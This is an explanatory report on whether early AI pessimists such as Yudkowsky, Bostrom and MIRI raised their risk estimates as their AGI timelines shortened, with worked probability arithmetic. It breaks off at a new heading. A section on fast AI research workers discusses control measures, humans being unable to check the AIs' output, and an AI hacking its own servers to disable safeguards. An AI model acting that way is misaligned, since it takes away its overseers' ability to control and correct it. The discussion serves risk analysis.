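# Did early AI pessimists change their risk estimates as their timelines shortened?

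## The forecasters and the claim under test

In the 2000s and early 2010s, a handful of writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, though many of them thought such AI was still decades away. Their concern is hard to explain if, as people often suppose, fear of AI comes mostly from expecting it soon.

The early pessimists now expect human-level AI much sooner than they once did. The best-known organisation among them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that human-level AI no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away. This shift makes the early pessimists' record useful for testing whether expected dates drive the fear of AI. If they do, the pessimists' fear should have grown as their expected dates moved closer, by roughly the amount that the change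 in dates can explain.

### The people and their institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was nearly the opposite of its present one. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because, by MIRI's account, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption once he looked into how to make such a system friendly, and the institute changed course around 2003. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post that openly picks out his weaker predictions, quotes him in 2001 expecting his own team's AI to pass the human level around 2008 or 2010. He later became the most prominent pessimist, but he was hopeful about AI when he thought it was less than ten years away.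 An argument about machine motives changed his mind, which fits poorly with the theory that pessimists' fear depends on their timelines.

Luke Muehlhauser directed the institute from 2011 to 2015. During those years it took its present name and moved from public outreach towards mathematical research, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, succeeded him and led MIRI until 2023. Soares is now its president and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Malo Bourgon, who joined in 2012, became chief executive in 2023 and wrote MIRI's 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky became chair of the board in the same 2023 reorganization, which MIRI said was because his views already had a large influence on its strategy.

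In the update, Bourgon writes that MIRI's staff differ in how hopeful they are about technical research, and one manager disagrees in a footnote with the new emphasis on policy. A statement published in MIRI's name is therefore weaker evidence of a leader's views than that leader's own words.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, came to the subject from academia. He was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and he now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to his press page, *Media resources and contact information*. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) took his argument to a far larger public, but he had made its central point much earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). There he warned that a superintelligence might become impossible to stop, so its designers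 had to give it human-friendly motivations from the start.

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views are not independent. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited, and the two later co-wrote a handbook chapter on AI ethics. *Superintelligence* also develops arguments that Yudkowsky had made earlier, as *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* points out. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Their later differences are more informative because they began with much the same case.

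### Dates, risks and the difference between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. The meaning of "superintelligence" has stayed fairly steady. In 2003, Bostrom defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position, defines it similarly.

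Usage of "AGI" varies much more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much higher bar than matching an ordinary person. A forecaster could give dates several years apart under the two definitions without changing their mind. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that she suspects this happens often, and that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind.

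In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive. People usually report only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and this hides the spread. Averages across people can also hide how much they disagree. In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers and got a median of nine years to AGI but a mean of 14.6, with one researcher answering 52 years.

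A risk estimate, often written p(doom), is a person's probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Conditional risk is the probability of that disaster *given* that AGI arrives at a stated time. A risk estimate can rise while conditional risk stays the same. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of going skiing this winter and, if they go, a 2% chance of breaking a leg. Their total chance of a skiing fracture is 1%. If a friend then books the trip and makes it certain, the total doubles to 2%, although the slopes are no more dangerous than before. If the friend also books it for early in the season, when thin snow leaves the rocks bare, the conditional chance goes up as well, and the total rises for both reasons.

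Shorter AI timelines make AGI more likely to arrive within a given period, and they may leave less time to make it safe.

The work of making AI safe is mostly called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend. MIRI first called this the Friendly AI problem. Soares was among the first to use the phrase "AI alignment", in 2014, according to *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with him in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

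MIRI's present position includes both a timeline and a conditional risk. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It also expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Neither statement is a total probability of doom, which would also require a view on whether anyone will build superintelligence. MIRI's policy work aims to ensure that no one does. Soares says the title of his book is conditional too. He told Exame that it should be read like a warning that the passengers will die if their bus goes over a cliff, and added that the bus can still stop.

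### The timeline-driven account

The claim under test is that people who give higher risk estimates do so mainly because they expect AGI sooner. It has a stronger and a weaker version.

The strong form of the claim is that timelines explain nearly all of a risk estimate. If so, two people with the same timeline should give about the same risk, whatever else they believe, and a person who changes their timeline should change their risk estimate to match. The weak form is that timelines explain only part of the estimate, and other beliefs explain the rest. This is hard to reject, because anyone who thinks extra years of preparation would help at all has to grant that losing those years adds some danger. The serious disagreement is about how much danger the lost years add.

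Cotra is one of the few people to state something like the strong form openly. She recalls on Planned Obsolescence that debates about the risk a decade ago often depended on whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as twenty years. Today even people who doubt the risk often expect AGI within ten years or less, but the disagreement about the danger remains. She says this disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines".

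She has a different timeline in mind, however. She thinks people are now divided over takeoff speed, meaning how long AI will take to transform the physical world after AGI. To measure it, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. People who believe in a fast takeoff expect unfathomably superhuman AI within months, and soon afterwards technologies that would have taken humans centuries to develop. People who believe in a slow takeoff still expect an unrecognisable world within several years. She suspects most sceptics think research would go modestly faster, or would merely avoid slowing down.

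If Cotra is right about the present, the strong form of the claim fails for the date of AGI, because that date no longer separates people who are worried from people who aren't. Her version avoids this problem by using the date of a later event. But takeoff speed is only partly a matter of timing. It also reflects how powerful a person thinks AI will become, which is different from a belief about dates even when it is expressed in years. This distinction matters a good deal for the early pessimists, because they expected AGI to be far off but takeoff to be very fast once it arrived.

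The strong form of the claim is also hard to reconcile with people who expect AI very soon and do not fear it. In November 2026 Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who co-hosts a show about AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he expects recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) within a year. He thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human, yet he puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He reasons that many AI systems and companies will compete, that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that these pressures will keep any single AI from taking control of the future. One person's view is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but timelines alone would not predict his risk estimate or those of the early pessimists, who feared AI even when they expected it to arrive later.

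### Rival explanations

In their writing, the forecasters repeatedly mention four other factors that could explain most of a risk estimate if timelines do not.

A forecaster's risk estimate depends partly on how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks it is very hard will see great danger in AGI whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060, unless they expect research in the extra thirty years to produce a solution. MIRI says its main reason for thinking the situation dire is that humanity understands far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task requires.

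Another is the kind of AI that people are building. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement writing a program that could rewrite itself. Today's systems come instead from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data. This change could move a risk estimate in either direction. It gives a reason for more worry because programmers cannot read a trained network's goals from its code. But in Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, an August 2026 interview, Bostrom observed that present systems speak natural language and understand human concepts. He added that their gradual improvement has left more time to prepare than a sudden breakthrough would have.

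How developers and governments act is a third candidate. Two people can agree on when AGI could come and how hard it is to align, and still disagree on whether companies will race ahead or states will stop them. Soares told Exame that the United States and China could treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring, and that an agreement between the two would be enough. The more likely a forecaster thinks such an agreement is, the lower their estimate of total risk, even if their opinion of the technology stays the same.

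Values differ from the rest because they mainly affect what people recommend. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, gives most weight to people already alive who could die waiting for better medicine. Someone who reasons this way may accept a gamble that a person concerned with all future generations would refuse, even if both put the same probability on disaster. Pessimists also do not necessarily dislike the technology. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

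### How to test the account

The first step is to calculate how far a shorter timeline alone could have raised a risk estimate, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the estimate rose "too much". The next is to compile two separate records, one of dated statements about when AGI would arrive and one of dated statements about the chance of catastrophe. The reasons people gave at the time then help to identify causes, because a single event can change both estimates. For example, the release of GPT-4 in 2023 persuaded some at MIRI that world-destroying AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. This bears on both when AGI might arrive and what kind of AI it might be, and the two are hard to separate.

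The report turns to other forecasters at the end because the early pessimists are, by definition, people who saw a large risk. Finding that some of them saw it while expecting AGI late is enough to cast doubt on the strong form of the claim, but it leaves open how often other people's risk estimates depend on their timelines.

Many published estimates combine a forecaster's timeline with their conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if AGI is built, so the two are hard to track separately. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reported that in October 2026 Soares put the probability of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. If he came to believe that AGI was fifteen years away, he would have to lower that figure sharply, even if he thought AGI just as deadly as before. Nobody can work out his timeline or his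 conditional risk from that figure alone. Estimates recalled years later may also be inaccurate, and Yudkowsky's figure for the early 2010s, "around the 50% range", is a later recollection.

Forecasters' actions are a poor substitute for stated risk estimates. In the same interview, Soares said that he does not save for retirement and has not paid into his old Google pension account for a decade. This is consistent with expecting the worst, but he had also left Google, and it does not show when his risk estimate passed 50%. MIRI's turn to policy work in 2023 is similarly ambiguous. MIRI said it made the change partly because it had less hope in technical solutions and partly because it had more hope that the public and governments would listen. The first reason would raise a risk estimate, and the second would lower it.

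Tone is even less reliable. When Yudkowsky talked in 2022 of dying "with dignity", he also gave a probability of catastrophe close to certainty, but people often sound grim or cheerful without giving a number. Bostrom said in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about his work, that one aim of *Superintelligence* was to draw attention to an existential risk that people should take seriously. An author with that aim will dwell on the danger whether he puts it at 5% or 50%. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) quotes more recent remarks in which Bostrom says he is impressed by the speed of recent developments and sees the world as on track towards AGI. Despite the headline, those remarks are about timelines and include no probability of catastrophe.

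## Calculating how far shorter timelines alone could raise a risk estimate

To work out a total risk estimate from a timeline and a set of conditional risks, a forecaster divides the future into periods. For each period they multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and they add up the results:

> Total risk = the sum, over all periods, of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives then)

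The chances of AGI arriving in each period have to add up to 100%, so someone who thinks AGI may never come adds a last period called "never", with a conditional risk of zero.

According to the strong form of the timeline-driven account, the pessimists only moved probability of AGI's arrival from later periods to earlier ones, and kept the same opinion of how dangerous AGI would be in each. This limits how far their total risk estimates could have risen. Because the chances of arrival add up to 100%, the total is a weighted average of the conditional risks, so it can't be higher than the highest conditional risk. Someone who thinks AGI would carry at most an 80% risk of catastrophe, whenever it came, cannot get to 81% by changing their dates. They get to 80% only if they become certain that AGI will arrive in the most dangerous period.

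If someone thinks AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived, expecting it sooner does not change their total risk estimate unless they also become more confident that it will arrive at some point.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented and do not describe any real forecaster.

| AGI arrives | Old chance of arrival | New chance of arrival | Old conditional risk | New conditional risk |
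|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 2035 to 2060 | 40% | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| After 2060 | 40% | 5% | 30% | 85% |

At first the forecaster's total risk is (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.3), which is 48%. She then expects AGI much sooner, but keeps the same conditional risk for each period. Her total becomes (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.15 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.3), or 73%. The shorter timeline alone adds 25 percentage points. Even shorter timelines could add at most seven more, because her highest conditional risk is 80%.

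To reach about 95%, she has to believe that AGI is more dangerous than she used to think. The new conditional risks in the last column bring her total to just over 95%. Most of this increase comes from the top row. Raising her conditional risk for AGI before 2035 from 80% to 97% adds almost 14 points to the total. Raising it for AGI after 2060 from 30% to 85% adds less than three, because she now thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive that late. For the same reason, if someone expects AGI soon, we can infer very little from their total about how dangerous they think AGI would be in 2070.

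Broad periods can make the limit look lower than it is. The forecaster's 80% for "before 2035" might be an average of 95% for AGI next year and 70% for AGI in 2034. If she became sure that AGI would arrive next year, her total would rise to 95%, even though she hadn't changed her mind about the danger at any date. Testing the strong form of the claim against a real person therefore requires knowing how dangerous they used to think very early AGI would be, even if they thought AGI was unlikely to arrive that soon.

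### Dividing the increase between dates and danger

The invented forecaster's total rose by about 47 points, from 48% to 95%. How much of that rise came from her shorter timeline depends on the order of the calculation.

If she changes her dates first, they add 25 points, or 53% of the increase. If she changes her conditional risks first, her total rises from 48% to 89%, and the new dates then add only six points, or 13% of the increase. The average of the two shares is 33%.

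The answers differ because arrival dates affect the estimate only when some dates are more dangerous than others. Under her old beliefs, AGI before 2035 was 50 points riskier than AGI after 2060, but under her new beliefs the gap is only 12 points. Someone who thinks AGI would almost certainly be fatal whenever it arrived has little reason to become more pessimistic on hearing that it is coming sooner. Economists face a similar difficulty when they split a wage gap between two groups into differences in qualifications and differences in pay for the same qualifications.

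Averaging treats both orders alike, but it doesn't show what changed the forecaster's mind, though her history might. If she decided in 2016 that alignment was much harder than she had thought, and shortened her timeline in 2022, the 13% figure follows the order in which she changed her beliefs. Dated statements can therefore settle some of what the arithmetic leaves open, but not where one event, such as the release of GPT-4, may have changed both beliefs at once.

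### Deadlines and odds

A risk estimate with a deadline, like the one Soares gave for the next decade, can rise steeply on a change of dates alone.

Suppose the forecaster had put the conditional risk at 50% in every period. Her total estimate would stay at 50% when her timelines shortened, but her estimate of catastrophe *by 2035* would rise from 10% (a 20% chance of arrival times 50%) to 40% (an 80% chance of arrival times 50%). The increase would come entirely from the higher chance of arrival before the deadline. This horizon effect is largest when the deadline is close, and it almost disappears when the deadline is so distant that nearly all the expected arrival dates already fell before it.

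The horizon effect also has a limit, so we can check whether it explains a real case. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a conditional risk of about 8%. If he had become certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, the horizon effect could have raised his estimate to about 8% at most. He soon more than doubled his original 5%. Unless he thought AI would be much more dangerous if it arrived early in that period, and had come to expect it early, he must also have raised his estimate of how dangerous such AI would be.

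Percentage points can also be misleading near certainty, so it helps to convert large risk estimates into odds. A 50% risk means odds of 1:1, and a 95% risk means odds of 19:1. In the worked example, the shorter timeline adds 25 points and roughly triples the odds of catastrophe, from 0.9:1 to 2.7:1. The new conditional risks add a similar 22 points but multiply the odds by more than seven, to about 20:1, and cut the forecaster's chance of a good outcome from 27% to less than 5%.

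Odds are a natural way to measure evidence, because in Bayes' rule new evidence multiplies a person's odds. To go from 50% to 95%, someone needs evidence 19 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If every doubling of the odds counts equally, the timeline's share of the increase in the worked example is 35% when the dates change first and 29% when they change last. These shares are much closer than the ones measured in percentage points, though this is partly a coincidence of the numbers used. Percentage points are the better measure for someone who wants to know how many lives are at stake.

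### Why fewer years might make AGI more dangerous

In the worked example, early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. Some of the early pessimists believed this too, and the main reason they gave was that early AGI would leave less time for research.

Serial work consists of steps that have to follow one another, so extra people can't speed it up much. Parallel work can be split among many people. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that Friendly AI research was more serial because it was more mathematical and depended more on insight, while work on unfriendly AI was more parallel because people could build it by cobbling together many pieces. Unfriendly AI would therefore gain more from a growing economy with more researchers and computing power. He gave no probabilities, but he said he would prefer a world in which unfriendly AI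 was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035, which shows that he thought a later arrival would be safer.

Soares illustrates the same idea with a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can split up 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, a company that brings it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it also funds all 900 person-years of the shareable research. In a model like this, the conditional risk jumps when the remaining time drops below 25 years, instead of rising smoothly as the date approaches, and losing more time after that does not change it.

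Some people dispute that safety research is especially serial. One reader of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* replied that institutions such as peer review already turn much naturally serial work into work that many people can share. Someone answering a later forum question, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, pointed to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the idea.

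*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is one of the few attempts to estimate how much each additional year before superintelligence lowers the risk. Its rough guess is that a superintelligence built immediately, in 2022, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those figures, if superintelligence arrives 20 years earlier, the risk is 20 percentage points higher. The paper describes both numbers as very uncertain. The 50% figure is a compromise between 90%, for a world that had done no alignment work, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which already accounts for the safety work he expects people to do.

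Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes instead that each year of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If *p* is the risk of launching now and *g* is the fraction removed each year, the risk of launching after *t* years is *p* × (1 − *g*)^*t*. If the starting risk is 95% and each year removes 2% of the remaining risk (invented figures, chosen to favor the strong form of the claim), AGI thirty years away carries a risk of 52% and AGI five years away carries a risk of 86%. A person with these beliefs could go from about even odds to deep pessimism mostly because their timelines shortened. But they would have to have believed all along that AGI built immediately would almost certainly be fatal, and that thirty years of work would remove nearly half of the risk.

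Even this example overstates the effect of shorter timelines, because it ignores the time that passed between the two forecasts. Suppose that in 2013 someone expected AGI in thirty years, in 2043, and that in 2026 the same person expects it in five years, in 2031. They have lost 12 years of preparation rather than 25, because researchers could use the 13 years between the forecasts. Under the same formula, AGI in 2031 comes after 18 years of work, and the risk is 66% instead of 86%. The person might think those 13 years achieved almost nothing, which could well be true. But then they have also learned something about how hard alignment is or how badly people are handling it, so their timeline is not the only thing that has changed.

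Time may also matter for politics. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, says that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and new institutions such as an international inspectorate need time to hire people and gain experience. If AGI arrives in three years, most of the institutions that deal with it will be ones that already exist.

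Longer timelines also bring some risks, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes a "hardware overhang", in which computing power has become so cheap by the time superintelligence is possible that many small teams can build it. They would be harder to monitor than a few large companies, and might have no money for safety staff. Wars could also wreck international cooperation in the meantime. The author expects alignment research to become more useful as AGI approaches, because researchers can then study systems more like AGI. Bostrom similarly thinks that safety research would advance fastest just after developers have a working system to test. If they are right, a forecaster who moves their AGI date twenty years earlier is mostly removing the less useful years of research, provided that developers still take their time at the end. Bostrom notes that the leading developer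 is now only a few months ahead, which leaves it little room to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares now put less emphasis on time. The companion website to their book answers the question *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) by saying that the problem is hard because mistakes are lethal as well as because time is short. They point out that scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until observations forced them to change their minds. With superintelligence, they think, the first serious error would kill everyone before anybody could correct it. A shorter timeline can't do much to raise the risk estimate of someone who believes this. Yudkowsky and Soares still see some value in time, though. As Bostrom points out, they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest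 creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help.

### Whether fast AI workers could replace the lost years

In 2013 Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, gave a reason to think that lost years might matter much less. He was writing in a thread on the LessWrong forum called *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Yudkowsky had written there that MIRI was starting early on what was probably "a highly serial time-sensitive task". Another user thought that humanity was probably doomed but that, if it survived, there was a good chance that MIRI would have made the difference.

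Shulman strongly disagreed with this combination of views. He argued that if 10 to 50 humans could solve AI safety and build AGI in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman but ran 1,200 times as fast should be able to do it in less than a month. At that speed, 50 years of thought takes about 15 days, and the AI team is ten times as large. Speed matters more than team size here because it shortens every step of a serial problem, which a larger human team could not do.

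He also gave reasons people might be able to use such workers safely. Designers could adjust the AIs' desires, test copies of them in detail and read their internal states. The AIs could then improve, step by step, the methods for controlling them, making it safer to use slightly more capable ones.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent writer on the forum, doubted that the AIs would have the right skills. He thought that making a superintelligence safe was largely a philosophical problem, and that an AI could easily be very good at achieving goals but unable to solve problems about consciousness or decision theory. Such an AI would probably help people build more powerful AI faster than it helped them make AI safe. When Shulman suggested that the AIs could predict human philosophical judgments, Dai answered that a system able to do that would probably already be dangerously superintelligent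 in other fields. He also worried that if the AIs did 50 years of work in a month, humans could check very little of it.

Shulman replied that people could give the AIs much smaller tasks, such as finding a proof of a lemma that a computer can check, or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. They could then chain these tasks together, have the AIs check one another and inspect a random sample of the work. He admitted that this approach carried some risk and depended heavily on international peace and cooperation, but claimed that it should lower very high estimates of risk.

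Their disagreement is mostly about whether AI can do the difficult part of safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also rejects the plan of building an expert AI researcher and leaving it to solve alignment. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a practical difficulty. Research can absorb only as many workers as people know how to coordinate, so several hundred AIs might spend much of their time duplicating each other's work or waiting for it. This weakens the part of Shulman's argument that relies on the number of AIs more than the part that relies on their speed. But faster thinking also has limited benefit, because a three-week experiment still takes three weeks when the scientist thinks 1,200 times as fast.

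Shulman's argument also shouldn't persuade someone who thinks that no human team could solve the problem in 50 years, since on that view an AI team that did the same work in a month would fail too. The argument is strongest against people who are fairly hopeful about slow human research and very afraid of losing the time for it, which is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

If Shulman is right, the conditional risk depends less on how many years pass before AGI than on how much time people have once AI can do research. He has since said, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that having two years instead of two months for certain alignment tasks could make an enormous difference, because at that stage an AI might hack its own servers and disable its safeguards. On this view, a forecaster who moves AGI from 2050 to 2030 may have little reason to raise their risk estimate,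 but they would have a strong reason if they came to expect a transition of two months instead of two years, even if they still expected AGI in 2050.

### Whether a pessimist could have expected to grow more worried

The early pessimists had long expected AGI to arrive eventually. In 2023 Carlsmith worked out how far people with that expectation should take AGI's approach into account from the beginning. He had noticed that many people, himself included, became more worried about AI each time a better system came out, even when they had expected the improvement.

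His argument starts from a rule of probability. A coherent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they expected their estimate to be higher on average next year, they would have a reason to raise it today.

People can still predict the likely direction of a change in their risk estimate. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that a future system, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%), or 42%. There is an 80% chance that this estimate will rise by eight points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

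The same rule limits how often an estimate can rise by a large factor. A coherent forecaster gives at most a 50% chance that their estimate will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Someone whose risk estimate is 50% can therefore give at most about a 53% chance that it will ever reach 95%. Such a rise is compatible with good reasoning, and is suspicious only if the person expected it. It should happen about half the time to people who are well calibrated when they start at 50% and who eventually learn the answer.

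News that AGI is coming should have little effect on the risk estimate of someone who was already confident it would come. Suppose a pessimist gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving eventually and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe whenever it arrived. Their total risk estimate would be 47.5%, and becoming certain that AGI was coming would raise it only to 50%. A sceptic who gave AGI the same 50% chance of causing catastrophe, but only a 10% chance of ever arriving, would go from 5% to 50%. Shorter timelines could therefore explain most of a former sceptic's alarm but hardly any of a pessimist's.

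The pessimist may still be surprised by how soon AGI is coming. That surprise can raise their total risk estimate to the extent that they think earlier AGI is more dangerous, but not above the highest risk they assign to any arrival date. For the estimate to rise further, they must change their mind about how dangerous AGI would be at a given date.

People can also make such a change without new evidence. Carlsmith says his own 5% was too low. It implied that he would look at machines that surpassed humans in science and strategy and feel about 92% sure that everything would be fine, and he realised that he would be much more frightened than that. He thinks people often treat a distant danger as less real than their stated beliefs imply, and correct themselves only when they see it up close. This kind of correction has the same effect in the formula as learning that AI is more dangerous,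 so we can distinguish the two only by the person's own account of why they changed their mind.

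## Recording when the early pessimists expected human-level AI

Any increase in the pessimists' risk estimates from shorter timelines would depend on how far their expected dates for human-level AI moved. That shift is hard to measure because they seldom forecast the same event twice, and some commonly repeated figures come from colleagues, readers or critics.

Second-hand reports of predicted dates can be wrong within months. In January 2002, a correspondent told Yudkowsky they had thought he was the one predicting a "hard take-off Singularity" in 2006, meaning that AI would rapidly improve itself and leave humans far behind. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he did not recall such a prediction. Three months earlier, another futurist had given 2006 as his own date and guessed that Yudkowsky's was 2008, so the correspondent had probably confused the two.

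The writer Kevin Kelly's list of futurists' predictions gives 2004 as the year Bostrom expected a singularity, although Bostrom spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. The year may come from Bostrom (1997), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which gives 2004 as the earliest date by which a supercomputer might match the brain's processing power.

It also matters which event a person is forecasting. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both expected a fast takeoff, so a date either gives for human-level AI is probably close to his date for superintelligence. This isn't true of everyone they are compared with.

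### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's first published date for a singularity was 25 years away. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he calculated in 1996 that it would occur in 2021. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and added a simple model of computers that speed up their own improvement. In a 1999 email, *Re: Singularity?*, he gave 2020 as the year by which other AI researchers would "think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. He said he would like to have it done by 2005.

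These early writings also contain target dates, which are easy to mistake for forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky explained why 2010 was the target date and why 2005 would be better, but he could have aimed for 2010 while thinking a later date was more likely.

By early 2001 Yudkowsky's forecasts had moved closer as well. He listed his reasons in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI had all advanced faster than he expected. He had also changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting a state pension, but now he asked how soon he would have to do something to get it done before the Singularity. This shifted his focus from the latest plausible date to the earliest, so part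 of the change in his forecasts needed no new evidence about AI.

The most precise statements date from October 2001. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a 90% probability that the Singularity would occur between 2005 and 2020. He thought a Singularity in 2050 was "absurd" and not worth planning for, barring nuclear war or a movement that destroyed the technology. In another message in the discussion, he described a curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010. He later explained that he had reached the 2005 to 2020 range by starting from his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and widening it until dates outside it seemed unlikely.

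Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That isn't quite enough reason to discard the forecast, because he gave the same range again in January 2002.

He said that without an organised drive for the Singularity, he would extend the end of his range only from 2020 to 2025. It is therefore unlikely that he expected AI so soon because he expected to build it himself, or that his dates slipped because he stopped trying.

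### Later dates, and a gap of thirty years within MIRI

In a 2009 conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky said it seemed obvious that people would build a self-improving AI in the next one to ten decades. His range now ran from about 2019 to 2109, which included the "absurd" year of 2050. Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable.

Luke Muehlhauser quoted this exchange in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which MIRI published while he was its director. He thought none of the usual methods of prediction worked well. Most surveys sampled enthusiasts, and trends in computing power could not be used to predict when anyone would write the necessary software. Writing it might take new mathematical insights, whose timing is very hard to predict. For example, in the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would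 probably live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none would see a proof of a third result, which was in fact proved first, within a few years.

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. These limits imply less than a 70% chance of AI by 2043 and more than a 30% chance by 2113, which is loose enough to allow a median as early as 2035 or as late as 2115.

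A more definite figure appears in a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, where a systems engineer who expected AGI in about 2025 asked Muehlhauser to explain his prediction of 2065. The engineer worried that a director who thought AGI was five decades off would neglect work needed within ten years. Muehlhauser neither disputed nor repeated the figure. He pointed to his earlier article and added that Yudkowsky's timelines were shorter than his, with a median of around 2035, if he remembered correctly. When the engineer predicted a hard takeoff in the 2020s, Muehlhauser answered that he needed a practical way to make "apocalypse bets". He also said that MIRI would have dropped its longer-term projects if it had expected AGI that soon.

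If both figures are right, MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, and its founder, Yudkowsky, were working on the same danger while their estimates for human-level AI differed by about thirty years. But both figures are secondhand. A reader attributed the 2065 estimate to Muehlhauser, and Muehlhauser recalled 2035 as Yudkowsky's.

### Bostrom and the experts

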